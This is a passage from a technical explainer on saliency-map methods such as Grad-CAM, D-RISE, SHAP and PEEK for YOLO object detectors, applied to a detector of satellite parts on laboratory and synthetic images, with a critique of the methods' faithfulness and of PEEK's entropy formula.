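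They also argue that gradient methods can't explain a miss because there is no detection to trace back from. That claim is too strong for YOLO networks, because an engineer can trace back from a rejected candidate near the missed object. But if no candidate even roughly fits the object, a gradient map will explain something other than the miss.

Ben Hassine applied D-RISE to cars that a detector had missed in aerial photographs. In one case the map suggested that a building in front of a car was lowering the detector's confidence. With the building blacked out, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51, above its threshold of 0.25.

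### SHAP and receptive-field HiResCAM

SHAP methods also compare images with different parts visible, but they use a rule from game theory to divide credit for the score among the regions. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, over all possible orders of adding the regions.

The table and the wall can be added in two orders. Adding the table first raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.7, and adding it after the wall raises it from 0.1 to 0.8. The table's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.6. The wall changes the similarity by −0.1 when added first and by 0.1 when added second, so its Shapley value is zero. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 with both hidden to 0.8 with both visible.

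With 50 regions there are about a million billion combinations, so practical methods estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Hogan's version of one such method, KernelSHAP, divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hides different combinations of them and matches the resulting boxes to the target. It can also start from a hand-drawn box, so it can be used for objects the detector missed. If the superpixels cover only the area around the target, the method can't give any credit to a table elsewhere in the room. Hogan also developed DetDSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by working backwards through the network.

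Kelly and colleagues reduce the number of detector runs by searching for a small set of pixels sufficient to reproduce each detection and by handling all the objects in an image at once. For images with ten objects, their method needed 271 runs of YOLO, compared with 2,071 for an earlier version that handled objects separately. But it restricts each explanation to the detected box, so it can't identify a cue in the background.

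HiResCAM takes the faster, gradient-based route and removes Grad-CAM's averaging step. It multiplies each feature value by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

L(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the earlier example of four cells, the result is 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the map highlights only the cell where the score is sensitive to change. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM reflects the locations used by any convolutional classifier that ends in one fully connected layer, provided the maps come from the last convolutional layer. YOLO networks don't end that way. Near the output, a candidate depends on one grid cell or a few neighbouring ones, so ordinary HiResCAM tends to produce a small blob near the centre of the box. The blob may mark the right cell, but it reveals little about which part of the image influenced that cell.

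Ben Hassine's receptive-field HiResCAM traces each of these cells back to the pixels. For every cell with non-zero heat, it computes how strongly each pixel affects the cell, smooths the result and multiplies it by the cell's heat. It then adds up the results for these cells and combines the maps of overlapping candidates. The method requires access to the whole network, but only one forward pass and a limited number of backward passes. It measures the size of each pixel's effect on a cell but not its direction, so a bright pixel may have strengthened or weakened the cell's response.

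The main differences between the methods are as follows.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Specific to a class and a box? | Can it explain a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | To a class; often not to a single box | Only from a rejected candidate |
| Eigen-CAM | Feature maps | One forward pass and a matrix decomposition | Neither | No, though it can show whether a layer responded to the object |
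| D-RISE | Images and candidate boxes | Thousands of forward passes | Both | Yes, from a hand-drawn box |
| KernelSHAP | Images and candidate boxes | Many forward passes, depending on the sample | Both | Yes, from a hand-drawn box |
| Receptive-field HiResCAM | Feature maps and gradients back to the pixels | One forward and several backward passes | Both | Only from a rejected candidate |

### Testing the maps

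A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what influenced the network, but there is no ground truth to check it against. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, describes research on evaluating these methods as limited and fragmented, with many studies borrowing their tests from image classification.

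The deletion test removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records the detector's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Suppose the image has three equal parts and the confidence starts at 0.9. Removing the parts in the order given by a good map might lower the confidence to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0, for an area of 0.28. The order given by a poor map might lower it to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0, for an area of 0.65. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

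Both tests create strange, partly erased images, and a drop in confidence may be caused by the erasure itself. They also work similarly to D-RISE, so they may favour it over methods that never alter the image.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on the object. This is quick to check but assumes that the detector relied on the object. If a table caused a false solar panel detection, or the Earth behind the satellite caused a correct one, a faithful map would score a miss.

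Petsiuk and colleagues ran all three tests on YOLOv3 detections in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their results include "Gradient", a simpler method that measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel.

| Method | Hottest point inside the box | Hottest point on the object's outline or interior | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
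| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE scored best on every test, though it only barely beat the simple gradient method on the deletion test. These results date from 2021, when the only alternatives were methods built for classifiers.

Newer methods have closed the gap with a fraction of the computation. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) compared several of them on transformer-based detectors, which use a different type of network from YOLOv5. These are their COCO results for one such detector, DINO, using class confidence for the insertion and deletion tests.

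| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.495 | 0.210 | 0.22 |
| ODAM | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.819 | 0.25 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 0.246 | 0.319 | 0.720 | 55.70 |
| EIVE | 0.318 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.08 |

ODAM, which adapts Grad-CAM to individual boxes, beat D-RISE in two of the three tests and was more than 200 times as fast. Grad-CAM's poor results therefore don't mean that gradient methods in general perform poorly. EIVE was faster still, but it builds its maps from a transformer's attention weights, which the standard YOLOv5 doesn't have.

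Xiang and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total heat that fell inside the object's box. For D-RISE on COCO, it was only 9% to 12%. The low share is probably due to the neutral heat that D-RISE gives to regions with no effect, like the wall in the four-mask example, and does not necessarily mean that the detectors relied on the background.

The tests covered only correct detections whose confidence and IoU were both above 0.5. An engineer investigating false or missed detections can't assume the methods would rank the same way on those.

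Ben Hassine's results come from a setting closer to satellite inspection, with small objects seen from unusual angles. The detector, YOLOv11, was trained to find vehicles in DLR's EAGLE collection of 748 large aerial photographs and reached an mAP@0.5 of about 0.78. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area for three sample images, so higher is better. The scores for the second image include corrections to two subtraction errors in the original. D-CLOSE is a method related to D-RISE that hides superpixels at several scales.

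| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| HiResCAM | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Receptive-field HiResCAM | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| D-RISE | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| D-CLOSE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Tracing the cells back to the pixels made a large difference in all three images. Ben Hassine concludes that the new method, receptive-field HiResCAM, is as faithful as D-RISE and D-CLOSE and runs about ten times faster. Three images are too few to establish this, but the results make the method worth trying on a satellite detector, since the steps that caused trouble for ordinary HiResCAM are common to the YOLO family.

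### Randomising the network

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The random weights contain nothing learned about satellites, so a map that still outlines the solar panels can't be showing what the detector learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produced much the same maps for trained and random classifiers. These methods were behaving like edge detectors, which trace outlines without any training. A second version of the test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on randomly assigned labels.

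*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied both tests to detectors. The study randomised the weights of Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0 and examined maps from the gradient methods guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without smoothing. It scored how much the maps changed, deducting points for faults such as edge tracing.

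All four combinations scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 but guided backpropagation scored only 1, because a checkerboard pattern remained after the weights were randomized. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. A method that passed on one detector may therefore fail on another.

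The evidence is thin, with only 15 images and scores based largely on visual judgement. The study also had no firm criterion for passing. It describes every method as passing because the maps changed, but Faster R-CNN as failing because of the checkerboards. In the random-label test, which used an SSD detector for marine debris, the maps changed for all the methods, though for some objects only in texture and intensity.

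Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures Adebayo and colleagues reported may result from the tasks used in the test. If a picture contains a single prominent object, for instance, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. Guided backpropagation passed their redesigned test, which combined several objects in one image.

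Passing a randomisation test rules out one serious fault in an explanation method, but it doesn't show that the method's maps for the trained detector are right. Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE maps became unintelligible when they randomised the detector. Any method that depends on the detector's output should produce this result, since a random detector has no sensible detections to preserve.

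Eigen-CAM computes its heat map from the detector's feature maps, without using the detection head. Randomising only the head's weights therefore ruins every box and label but leaves the heat map unchanged, while randomising the early layers changes the feature maps and so the heat map. To see which parts of the satellite detector each map depends on, an engineer should randomise the network in stages, beginning with the head. Hogan ran such a staged test on Grad-CAM with YOLOv5.

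### Matching the method to the error

Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM suit a first look at a long video because they are fast. At about 0.2 seconds per map, 1,800 frames take about six minutes. If the maps repeatedly highlight the same door frame, the engineer can run D-RISE on a few of those images to see whether hiding the door frame affects a particular bounding box.

When a detector assigns the wrong class, two D-RISE maps, one for each class, are more useful than one. Petsiuk and colleagues compared the maps for "microwave" and "monitor" when a detector confused the two, and the difference highlighted the area around the screen. An engineer could make the same comparison for a solar panel labelled "body". When the box is badly placed, it is more useful to explain an output such as the box's width, which gradient methods can do directly. Ben Hassine, for example, produced separate maps for the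 width and height of vehicle boxes.

Missed thrusters will be the hardest errors to explain. The Florida detector found only about 1% of thrusters in the laboratory, and for many of the rest it may produce no candidate that closely matches the thruster under any mask. The D-RISE weights would then all be near zero, and stretching the colour scale would turn tiny random differences into bright spots. Printing the highest similarity beside the map would reveal this problem, as would a second run with new random masks, because bright spots caused by chance would move.

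## Computing a PEEK map from the detector's internal signals

PEEK, the method that Meni and colleagues developed for their satellite detector, turns one layer's feature maps into a heat map with a short calculation. Like Eigen-CAM, it needs no backward pass, and the engineer chooses a layer but doesn't have to specify a class or box. PEEK can therefore produce a map even when the detector finds nothing in an image.

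### From feature maps to a heat map

The engineer runs an image through the detector and stores the feature maps from one module. In YOLOv5s, the small version of the network that the Florida group used, module 4 turns a 640-pixel image into 128 feature maps of 80 by 80 cells. Each grid position then has 128 values, one from each map.

Some of these values are negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Meni and colleagues therefore raise each map by the size of its own lowest value. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at row i and column j, and mₖ is the lowest value anywhere in that map, the shifted value is:

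Sₖ(i, j) = Aₖ(i, j) + |mₖ|

A map containing −2, 0 and 3 becomes 0, 2 and 5. The differences between positions stay the same, so any strong peaks remain.

PEEK then takes all the shifted values at one position, multiplies each by its natural logarithm and adds up the products:

P(i, j) = Σₖ Sₖ(i, j) × ln Sₖ(i, j)

A shifted value of 0 contributes 0. Software has to handle this case separately because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and every map with a negative minimum contains at least one zero after the shift.

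Repeating the sum at every position gives a grid of intensities, which the software enlarges to the size of the image and lays over it. Enlarging the grid adds no detail, and at module 9 each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel thruster can fit inside one. The filters also respond to an area larger than the cell, so a bright spot from a deep layer gives only a rough location.

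### Why PEEK intensity is not entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p. It equals 0 when one outcome is certain and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Calculating it for the values at one position requires first dividing them by their total so that they add up to 1. PEEK omits this division, which changes the results considerably, as an example with three filters shows.

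| Shifted values at one position | PEEK intensity | Shannon entropy after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 8.05 | 0 |
| 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 23.03 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −1.08 | 1.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The filter responses at the first two positions both total 5. PEEK intensity is higher at the first, where a single filter produced the whole response, while Shannon entropy is higher at the second, where the three filters responded equally. Doubling the values at the first position nearly triples its PEEK intensity and leaves its entropy at 0.

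A little algebra gives the exact relation between the two measures. If T is the total of the shifted values and H is their Shannon entropy after division, then:

P = T ln T − T × H

For the first two positions, T ln T is 8.05. The first has no entropy, so its value stays at 8.05, while entropy lowers the second by about 5.5. Among positions with the same total, those with more entropy are therefore darker on a PEEK map. The formula gives higher values to activation that is strong and concentrated in a few filters.

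The brightest positions in a PEEK map have the lowest entropy as its developers, Meni and colleagues, define it, although they call the bright areas "high-entropy" locations. They define entropy as −x ln x, a form they take from convex optimisation, but then put a second minus sign in front of the sum, which cancels the first. Meni's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Decoding Neural Networks*, also presents PEEK as a tool for visualising entropy across feature maps.

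Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) state in *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* that PEEK calculates Shannon entropy. They interpret a high score as a sign that the network applied more diverse filters to that part of the image. Under the 2024 formula, however, spreading the same total over more filters lowers the score. To check which version a PEEK program computes, users can enter the first two rows of the table as shifted values. The 2024 formula gives 8.05 and 2.55, and Shannon entropy gives 0 and 1.10.

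Other researchers convert network values to probabilities before calculating entropy. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, and then calculates one Shannon entropy for a whole layer. The values 5, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.08, while three equal values give 1.10, and a high result indicates ambiguity. *KneeXNet-2.5D*, a system that outlines cartilage in knee scans, calculates entropy at each pixel from the probabilities of the tissue classes, so a high value marks a place where the system is unsure of the tissue. An engineer used to such maps could easily mistake a bright area on a PEEK map for uncertainty. A door frame that is bright on a PEEK map produced strong activation, and the detector may have been quite certain that it was background.

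The theory that inspired PEEK concerns a different quantity again. Meni, White and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*, define the entropy of a layer's values through their probability density, which describes how often each combination of values occurs across many inputs. That density is almost never known for images, and estimates are unreliable when a layer has thousands of values. The 2023 paper avoids the problem by calculating only the change in entropy from one layer to the next. For input X and an invertible matrix of weights W, the rule is:

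H(WX) = H(X) + ln |det W|

The last term measures how much the weights stretch or compress the data. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image and can't explain why one part of a photograph is brighter than another. It was meant to guide training, and it improved accuracy and shortened training on standard image tasks. Meni and colleagues acknowledge that extending this result to PEEK is a hypothesis, so it needs its own evidence.

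### The effect of weak activations

Between 0 and 1, x ln x is negative. It falls to its lowest value, −0.37, when x is about 0.37, then rises to 0 at x = 1. A weakly active position can therefore score below an inactive one. In the table, three values of 0.3 give −1.08, while three zeros give 0. Three values of 1 also give 0, so PEEK can't distinguish that position from an inactive one.

A shifted value of zero marks the lowest output in a map, which may not be an output of zero. YOLOv5 applies a function called SiLU to its filter outputs, and SiLU never returns less than about −0.28. In a map that reaches this minimum, an output of zero, meaning no response, becomes 0.28 after the shift and scores −0.36, nearly the lowest score possible. Areas where the filters don't respond are therefore dark, as a reader would expect.

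The formula scores slightly negative outputs, which lie between 0 and 0.28 after the shift, higher than an output of zero. With 256 filters, a position where every output was zero would score about −91, while one where every output was at its minimum would score 0 and look brighter. These cases are extreme, but they show that a faint patch on a PEEK map may not come from any positive response. Strong peaks are more trustworthy because they easily outweigh the small terms. For example, a single shifted value of 30 adds 102 to the score.

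### What a bright region can tell the engineer

Like an Eigen-CAM map, a PEEK map shows where a layer was strongly active but not which box or class that activity supported. If the map shows high activity inside a false solar panel box, the object there may have caused the false detection, but the layer might respond just as strongly to that object in frames where the detector draws no box.

The intensity also depends on the scale of a filter's outputs, which can change without affecting the detections. Suppose an engineer halved all the outputs of one filter and doubled every later weight that uses them. The detector would draw exactly the same boxes, but a shifted value of 5 from that filter would become 2.5, and its contribution to the PEEK map would fall from 8.05 to 2.29. The map changes because PEEK measures the size of the activations without accounting for the later weights, which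 matter just as much to an activation's importance.

For the same reason, a dark region may still have affected the result. A few weak activations can change a predicted box if later weights amplify them. Moderate activity spread over many filters also looks darker than the same total activity concentrated in one filter.

Some apparent findings follow from the PEEK formula. Module 16 of YOLOv5 stacks the feature maps from module 4 on top of an enlarged set from deeper in the network. PEEK shifts each map separately and adds the results, so the map for module 16 is exactly the sum of the maps for its two inputs. Meni and colleagues present this map as a demonstration that the module successfully combines well-defined features with more abstract ones, but any two sets of feature maps would add up like this, whether or not the detector made good use of them. Module 11 only copies each cell into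 a finer grid, so its PEEK map must match the previous module's. Modules 19 and 22, which Meni and colleagues also use to explain errors, join earlier maps in the same way as module 16. Modules 17, 20 and 23 are better places to see what the network does with the combined features, because they process them and pass the results to the detection head.

### Speed and the developers' case for PEEK

Meni and colleagues timed PEEK and Eigen-CAM computing heat maps for 23 layers of YOLOv5. They averaged ten runs on the same frames and found PEEK 100 to 1,000 times faster, depending on the layer. PEEK needs one logarithm and one multiplication per value in a layer, while Eigen-CAM needs a matrix decomposition. Both methods took longest on the layers with the most values, such as module 16. For a 640-pixel image, that module has about 1.6 million values, eight times as many as module 9.

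Part of the speed gap between PEEK and Eigen-CAM may depend on the software, because Eigen-CAM uses only the strongest pattern, and some algorithms can find it without a full decomposition. Still, PEEK is fast enough to run on every layer of every frame. If an Eigen-CAM map took 0.2 seconds, a PEEK map would take at most 0.002 seconds, and maps for all 23 layers of the 1,800 laboratory frames would take less than a minute and a half, plus the time to run the detector.

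PEEK's speed advantage over Grad-CAM is smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues timed explanation methods on two image classifiers over 300 iterations, including the time to run the classifier. With VGG16, a large standard network, PEEK took less than 0.01 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took about 0.01. With a small network, PEEK took less than 0.001 seconds and Grad-CAM about 0.005. Both methods are fast enough for a team studying recorded video on the ground, so the choice should depend on what the maps can explain.

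The developers also argue that a wrong class prediction distorts the maps of methods such as Grad-CAM but leaves a PEEK map unchanged. Like an Eigen-CAM map, a PEEK map does not depend on the predicted class, so it helps with missed objects but does not help explain why the detector chose the wrong class.

The third argument is visual. Meni and colleagues consider PEEK more explanatory than Eigen-CAM because the brightest areas of its maps stayed closer to the satellite and its detected parts. Like the pointing game, this argument assumes that the detector relied on the object and not on its background.

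### Tests of faithfulness

Meni and colleagues judged the PEEK maps by eye. They reported no deletion, insertion or randomisation test on the satellite detector, so their paper doesn't establish that the bright regions influenced the boxes the detector predicted.

Chakraborty and colleagues, who include two of PEEK's original developers, did test faithfulness, but on networks that classify photographs of pets as cats or dogs. In a one-step version of the deletion test, they set the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest to zero in 1,478 images and measured how often the classifier was still right. VGG16 was still right 89.9% of the time with PEEK's top pixels blanked, 72.5% with LIME's, and 34.7% with Grad-CAM's. (LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the results.) They concluded that PEEK was the least faithful of the four methods they compared.

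The Grad-CAM figure probably exaggerates the difference. Random guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 34.7% suggests that the blanked areas pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer as well as removing useful information. The arrangement of the altered pixels also affects the result. In a related experiment with VGG16, strong noise did more damage on randomly chosen pixels than on the highest-ranked pixels for all four methods. A method can therefore look more or less faithful depending on whether its top pixels are clustered or scattered.

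Which methods did well also depended on the classifier. On the smaller network, blanking based on LIME reduced accuracy to 43.9%, while blanking based on Grad-CAM reduced it only to 75.7%. PEEK did poorly on both networks, so its poor result is less likely to be specific to VGG16.

Another experiment added a small amount of random noise to the trained weights and compared each map's top 10% of pixels before and after. The score was the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. PEEK averaged 0.06 on the small network, close to the score of about 0.05 expected from two random selections, so its top pixels changed almost completely. But every method scored 0.12 or less on that network, possibly because the noise had damaged the classifier itself, in which case a faithful map should change too. On VGG16, Grad-CAM's maps stayed fairly stable despite the noise, scoring 0.64,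 while PEEK averaged 0.16.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the 2024 formula. If Chakraborty and colleagues' software computed Shannon entropy, as their description implies, it ranked many positions differently from that formula. They also attribute PEEK's speed to using few "sampled perturbations", although the published method doesn't alter the image. The results are still a good reason to test PEEK on the satellite detector before relying on it. An engineer could blank the regions that are brightest in the PEEK map, blank random regions of the same size and shape elsewhere, and compare the effects on each box.

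### Using PEEK to remove layers

In the 2024 dissertation, Meni used PEEK for pruning, or removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. The method prunes layers whose PEEK values have low variance, on the assumption that they contribute little to the result. Meni reports that this reduced computation and memory use without loss of accuracy, making the networks more suitable for small computers such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson.

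Pruning is easier to verify than a heat map, because an engineer can remove the layer and measure accuracy again. PEEK is only needed to find good candidates for removal. It could still produce poor ones because it is sensitive to the size of the activations. A layer with small outputs will tend to have low PEEK variance even if later weights amplify those outputs.

Overall accuracy on familiar images would be too weak a check for a pruned satellite detector. The Florida detector already missed nearly all the thrusters in the laboratory, so missing the rest too would barely change its average score. A layer might also matter only under hard sidelight or for an unusual panel design. So the pruned detector needs the same laboratory tests as the original, with recall measured separately for each component.

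## What the explanations showed on laboratory and synthetic images

Meni and colleagues used PEEK to study two images in detail. One was a dark photograph of the mock-up satellite, on which the detector made two mistakes. The other was a frame from a synthetic video, showing the satellite in front of the Earth. They also made Eigen-CAM maps of both images for comparison.

### A table labelled as a solar panel

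In the laboratory photograph, the detector found a solar panel and the antenna. It missed the body and drew another "solar panel" box at the far right of the frame, where a person could see almost nothing.

The PEEK maps of modules 7, 16 and 19 were bright on the satellite, on several round and square patches around it, and at the far right. In modules 16 and 19, the bright area on the right had a clear shape and coincided with the false box. When Meni and colleagues brightened the photograph, they found objects that the black paint and curtains had not completely hidden. The patches were air vents, a camera and a door frame, and the shape on the right was a table.

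Meni and colleagues concluded that these objects could be confusing the detector and that the table explained the false panel. The table is a plausible cause because it is flat and straight-edged like a solar panel, and the box and the bright area were both located there. But strong activity alone was not enough to cause a false detection, since the vents, the camera and the door frame were also bright and the detector put no box on any of them.

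The rejected candidates might show why the detector mistook the table for a solar panel but not the vents. Suppose the confidence threshold was 0.25 and a candidate over one of the vents scored 0.24 as a solar panel. The detector would have only narrowly rejected the vent, and slightly stronger light might make it a second false detection. A score of 0.001 would mean that the later layers had ruled it out despite strong activity in earlier ones.

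The edge of the frame may also have contributed to the false panel. When a filter reaches the border of an image, part of it extends past the last pixel, and the network fills the gap with zeros. This artificial boundary can produce strong responses whatever the picture shows. Eigen-CAM's map of module 16 was bright on the satellite and along the edges of the photograph, including the area of the false panel. On the synthetic image, its maps of modules 16 and 19 were brightest at the boundaries. A photograph with the table further from the edge would help separate the two explanations.

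Meni and colleagues found Eigen-CAM much less helpful here because its other maps did little to explain the errors. PEEK showed a distinct shape for them to look for. They say the faintly visible objects were noticeable only because of PEEK. That is believable for the vents, the camera and the door frame, which had no boxes. The table is a weaker example, because the false box already marked its position and was reason enough to brighten the photograph.

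### The fixtures from early to late modules

Other PEEK maps show how the network's response to the room changed from one module to the next. In module 5, the satellite, the metal tracks on the floor and a door frame on the left were all bright, and the satellite's panels, body and antenna blurred together. After the next stage of processing, the tracks and door frame were dimmer relative to the satellite, and the satellite's parts were more distinct. This suggests that the network had learned to suppress some of the clutter.

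In module 16, however, distinct shapes on the back wall were bright again. Module 16 includes the maps from module 4, so the shapes could have come directly from there, even if no later module had responded to them.

The same problem affects the evidence about the table. Some of the table's brightness in module 16 may come from module 4, whose filters could respond to the edges of almost any rectangle. Module 19 provides better evidence because both of its inputs have been through more processing.

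An engineer could learn more about why the detector drew the false box by finding out which of the three prediction grids produced it. Modules 17, 20 and 23 supply the grids with 8-, 16- and 32-pixel spacing, respectively. If the table was bright in the heatmap for the module that supplied the box, the evidence that the table caused the error would be stronger, though still not proof.

### The missed body

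For the same photograph, the PEEK maps of modules 19 and 22 were bright on the antenna but dim on the body around it. Meni and colleagues took this to mean that the detector was focusing only on the antenna. If so, the network had extracted too little information about the body to detect it.

Weak features are only one possible reason for a miss. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced objects missed by Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to five kinds of failure inside the detector. RetinaNet, like YOLOv5, is a single-stage detector that starts from template boxes. The last column applies their categories to the missed body.

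| Failure | What goes wrong | Could it explain the missed body? |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | No starting box fits the object | Unlikely, because single-stage detectors start with so many boxes |
| Bad adjustment | A starting box fits, but the network moves or resizes it badly | Yes |
| Wrong class | A box fits, but only a wrong class scores above the threshold | Unlikely, because the wrong label would normally appear in the output |
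| Taken for background | A box fits, but no class scores above the threshold | Yes |
| Wrong box kept | Duplicate removal deletes the correct box in favour of a worse one of the same class | Unlikely, because the worse "body" box would remain |

Meni and colleagues mention no "body" box and no wrong label on the body, so the most likely failures are a bad adjustment and a low score. To tell which occurred, an engineer would compare each of the detector's candidates with the hand-drawn body box and read the scores of those with an IoU of at least 0.5. If one of them had a body confidence of 0.20, just below a threshold of 0.25, the detector would have located the body but scored it too low, and the claim that it was focusing only on the antenna would be wrong.

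This check is worthwhile because the way an error looks can be misleading about its cause. Miller and colleagues found that when a detector drew a badly placed box around an object, the failure was usually in classification rather than in the part of the network that positions boxes.

Even the bright antenna is ambiguous, because YOLOv5 predicts each object from grid cells near the object's centre, and each cell in module 22 is 32 pixels wide. If the antenna was near the middle of the body in this view, the same cells would have had to predict both parts, and activity there might have supported a body candidate as well as the antenna. PEEK also plays down activity spread over many filters, so a dark area on the body doesn't prove that the network lacked useful information about it.

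Lighting is another possible cause, as it was for the bodies missed in the 12-set test. If most of the light in Meni and colleagues' photograph fell on the antenna, the body may have been dark on the map because it was poorly lit.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article for Florida Tech's magazine, White, one of PEEK's developers, writes that the method can often reveal the correct output when the network fails to produce it, and that the group was working on a fail-safe based on this. The article gives no figures. The missed body is a difficult case for such a fail-safe because the maps were also weak where the correct answer should have been.

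### The Earth behind the satellite

On the synthetic frame, Meni and colleagues compared PEEK and Eigen-CAM in five modules.

| Module | PEEK | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges, especially on the satellite | Edges, especially on the satellite |
| 7 | Bright on the Earth, but brightest on the satellite | Brightest on the Earth |
| 16 and 19 | Brightest on the satellite, with some activity on the Earth and in empty space | Brightest at the image boundaries, with little on the satellite |
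| 22 | Bright where the detector drew its boxes | Bright on the areas around the boxes as well |

The researchers concluded that the Earth interfered with both methods, though much less with PEEK. But both methods start from the same activations, so if the strongest pattern in module 7 came from the Earth, Eigen-CAM correctly showed it.

To see how the maps can disagree, suppose a layer has two filters. The first outputs 3 in each of the ten cells covering the Earth and 0 everywhere else. The second outputs 6 in the single cell covering the satellite and 0 everywhere else.

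Eigen-CAM ranks patterns by their sum of squares over the whole image. The Earth's ten cells of value 3 contribute 10 × 3² = 90, and the satellite's one cell of value 6 contributes 6² = 36. Eigen-CAM therefore shows only the Earth's pattern, with a heat of 3 on the Earth and 0 on the satellite. PEEK scores each cell separately, giving 3 ln 3 = 3.3 on the Earth and 6 ln 6 = 10.8 on the satellite, so its map is brightest on the satellite.

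The size of the background also affects the Eigen-CAM map. If the Earth covered only three cells, it would contribute 27, less than the satellite's 36, and the map would switch to the satellite even though the response to each patch of the Earth would be no weaker.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also made maps from the second-strongest pattern. In their sample photographs, this pattern supported different categories from the first. In the ten-cell example, the second map would show the satellite. They designed Eigen-CAM for a network's last convolutional layer, but Meni and colleagues applied it to early and middle modules, including those that join feature maps from different depths, so the comparison may have understated what Eigen-CAM can show.

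Meni and colleagues report no false or missed detection caused by the Earth in this frame, so the early activity doesn't explain a known failure. By module 22 the PEEK map was concentrated on the detections, as one would expect if the network had learned to discount the background. The early activity is still a reason to test the detector on images with the Earth in the background.

*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) gives better evidence that an Earth background can make an image harder to interpret. It reports on a competition in which 48 teams estimated the position and orientation of a known satellite. The report measured the difficulty of each synthetic test image by the best estimate submitted for it. Images with a black background were generally easier than those showing the Earth. The hardest showed the Earth behind a small, distant satellite that even people had trouble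 spotting.

These results measure errors rather than internal activity, and they don't depend on the weaknesses of a single network. But the task was different, and the hardest images combined two difficulties, so the results don't show how much of the error the background caused.

### Which problems could persist in orbit

Some of these findings concern objects found only in the test room, but the tendencies behind them could also affect detection in space. The last column of this table is inference because Meni and colleagues did not test the detector on orbital images.

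| Finding | Present in orbit? | What might happen there |
|---|---|---|
| A table labelled as a solar panel | No | False panels on other faint rectangles |
| Activity on vents, a camera, a door frame and floor tracks | No | Strong responses to other clutter |
| A missed body | Yes | Similar misses in uneven light |
| Activity on the Earth | Yes | False or missed parts in front of clouds or the Earth's edge |

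The table is a laboratory artefact, but if the detector accepts almost any faint rectangle as a solar panel, it might also mistake a dimly lit body panel or part of the chaser's own structure for one. The Florida group hopes to use swarms of small spacecraft, so the detector might also correctly label a solar panel that belongs to another chaser instead of the target. One photograph of one table is too little evidence to say how likely any of this is.

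Artefacts like this can also make a detector look worse than it is. Each false panel detection on the table lowers precision and can lower mAP, but does not affect recall. If the table caused many false detections, the room would explain some of the performance gap between the web and laboratory images, but not the antennas and thrusters that the detector missed.

The effect on a mission would depend on the guidance software. In the Florida group's design, satellite bodies attract the chaser, while fragile parts such as solar panels and antennas repel it. A falsely detected panel could therefore push the chaser away from empty space or block a safe approach. If the detector missed a body, the chaser would have nothing there to attract it.

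The laboratory analysis rests mainly on one photograph from a set of 1,800 labelled frames, and the Earth finding on one synthetic frame. A few other maps illustrate how the modules work. Meni and colleagues give no error rate for the table, the other fixtures or the Earth, so readers can't tell whether the examples are typical.

The error rate for the table would be easy to obtain if the camera stayed still while the mock-up turned, because the table would be in the same place in every frame and the false panels there could be counted without heat maps. The table would be a major source of error if a false panel appeared there in 1,500 of the 1,800 frames, but a minor one if it appeared in only 15. PEEK's heat maps could then help compare the table's brightness in frames with and without the false box. If the brightness was the same in both, it would not explain why the box appeared.

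### Recovering cues from a pose network

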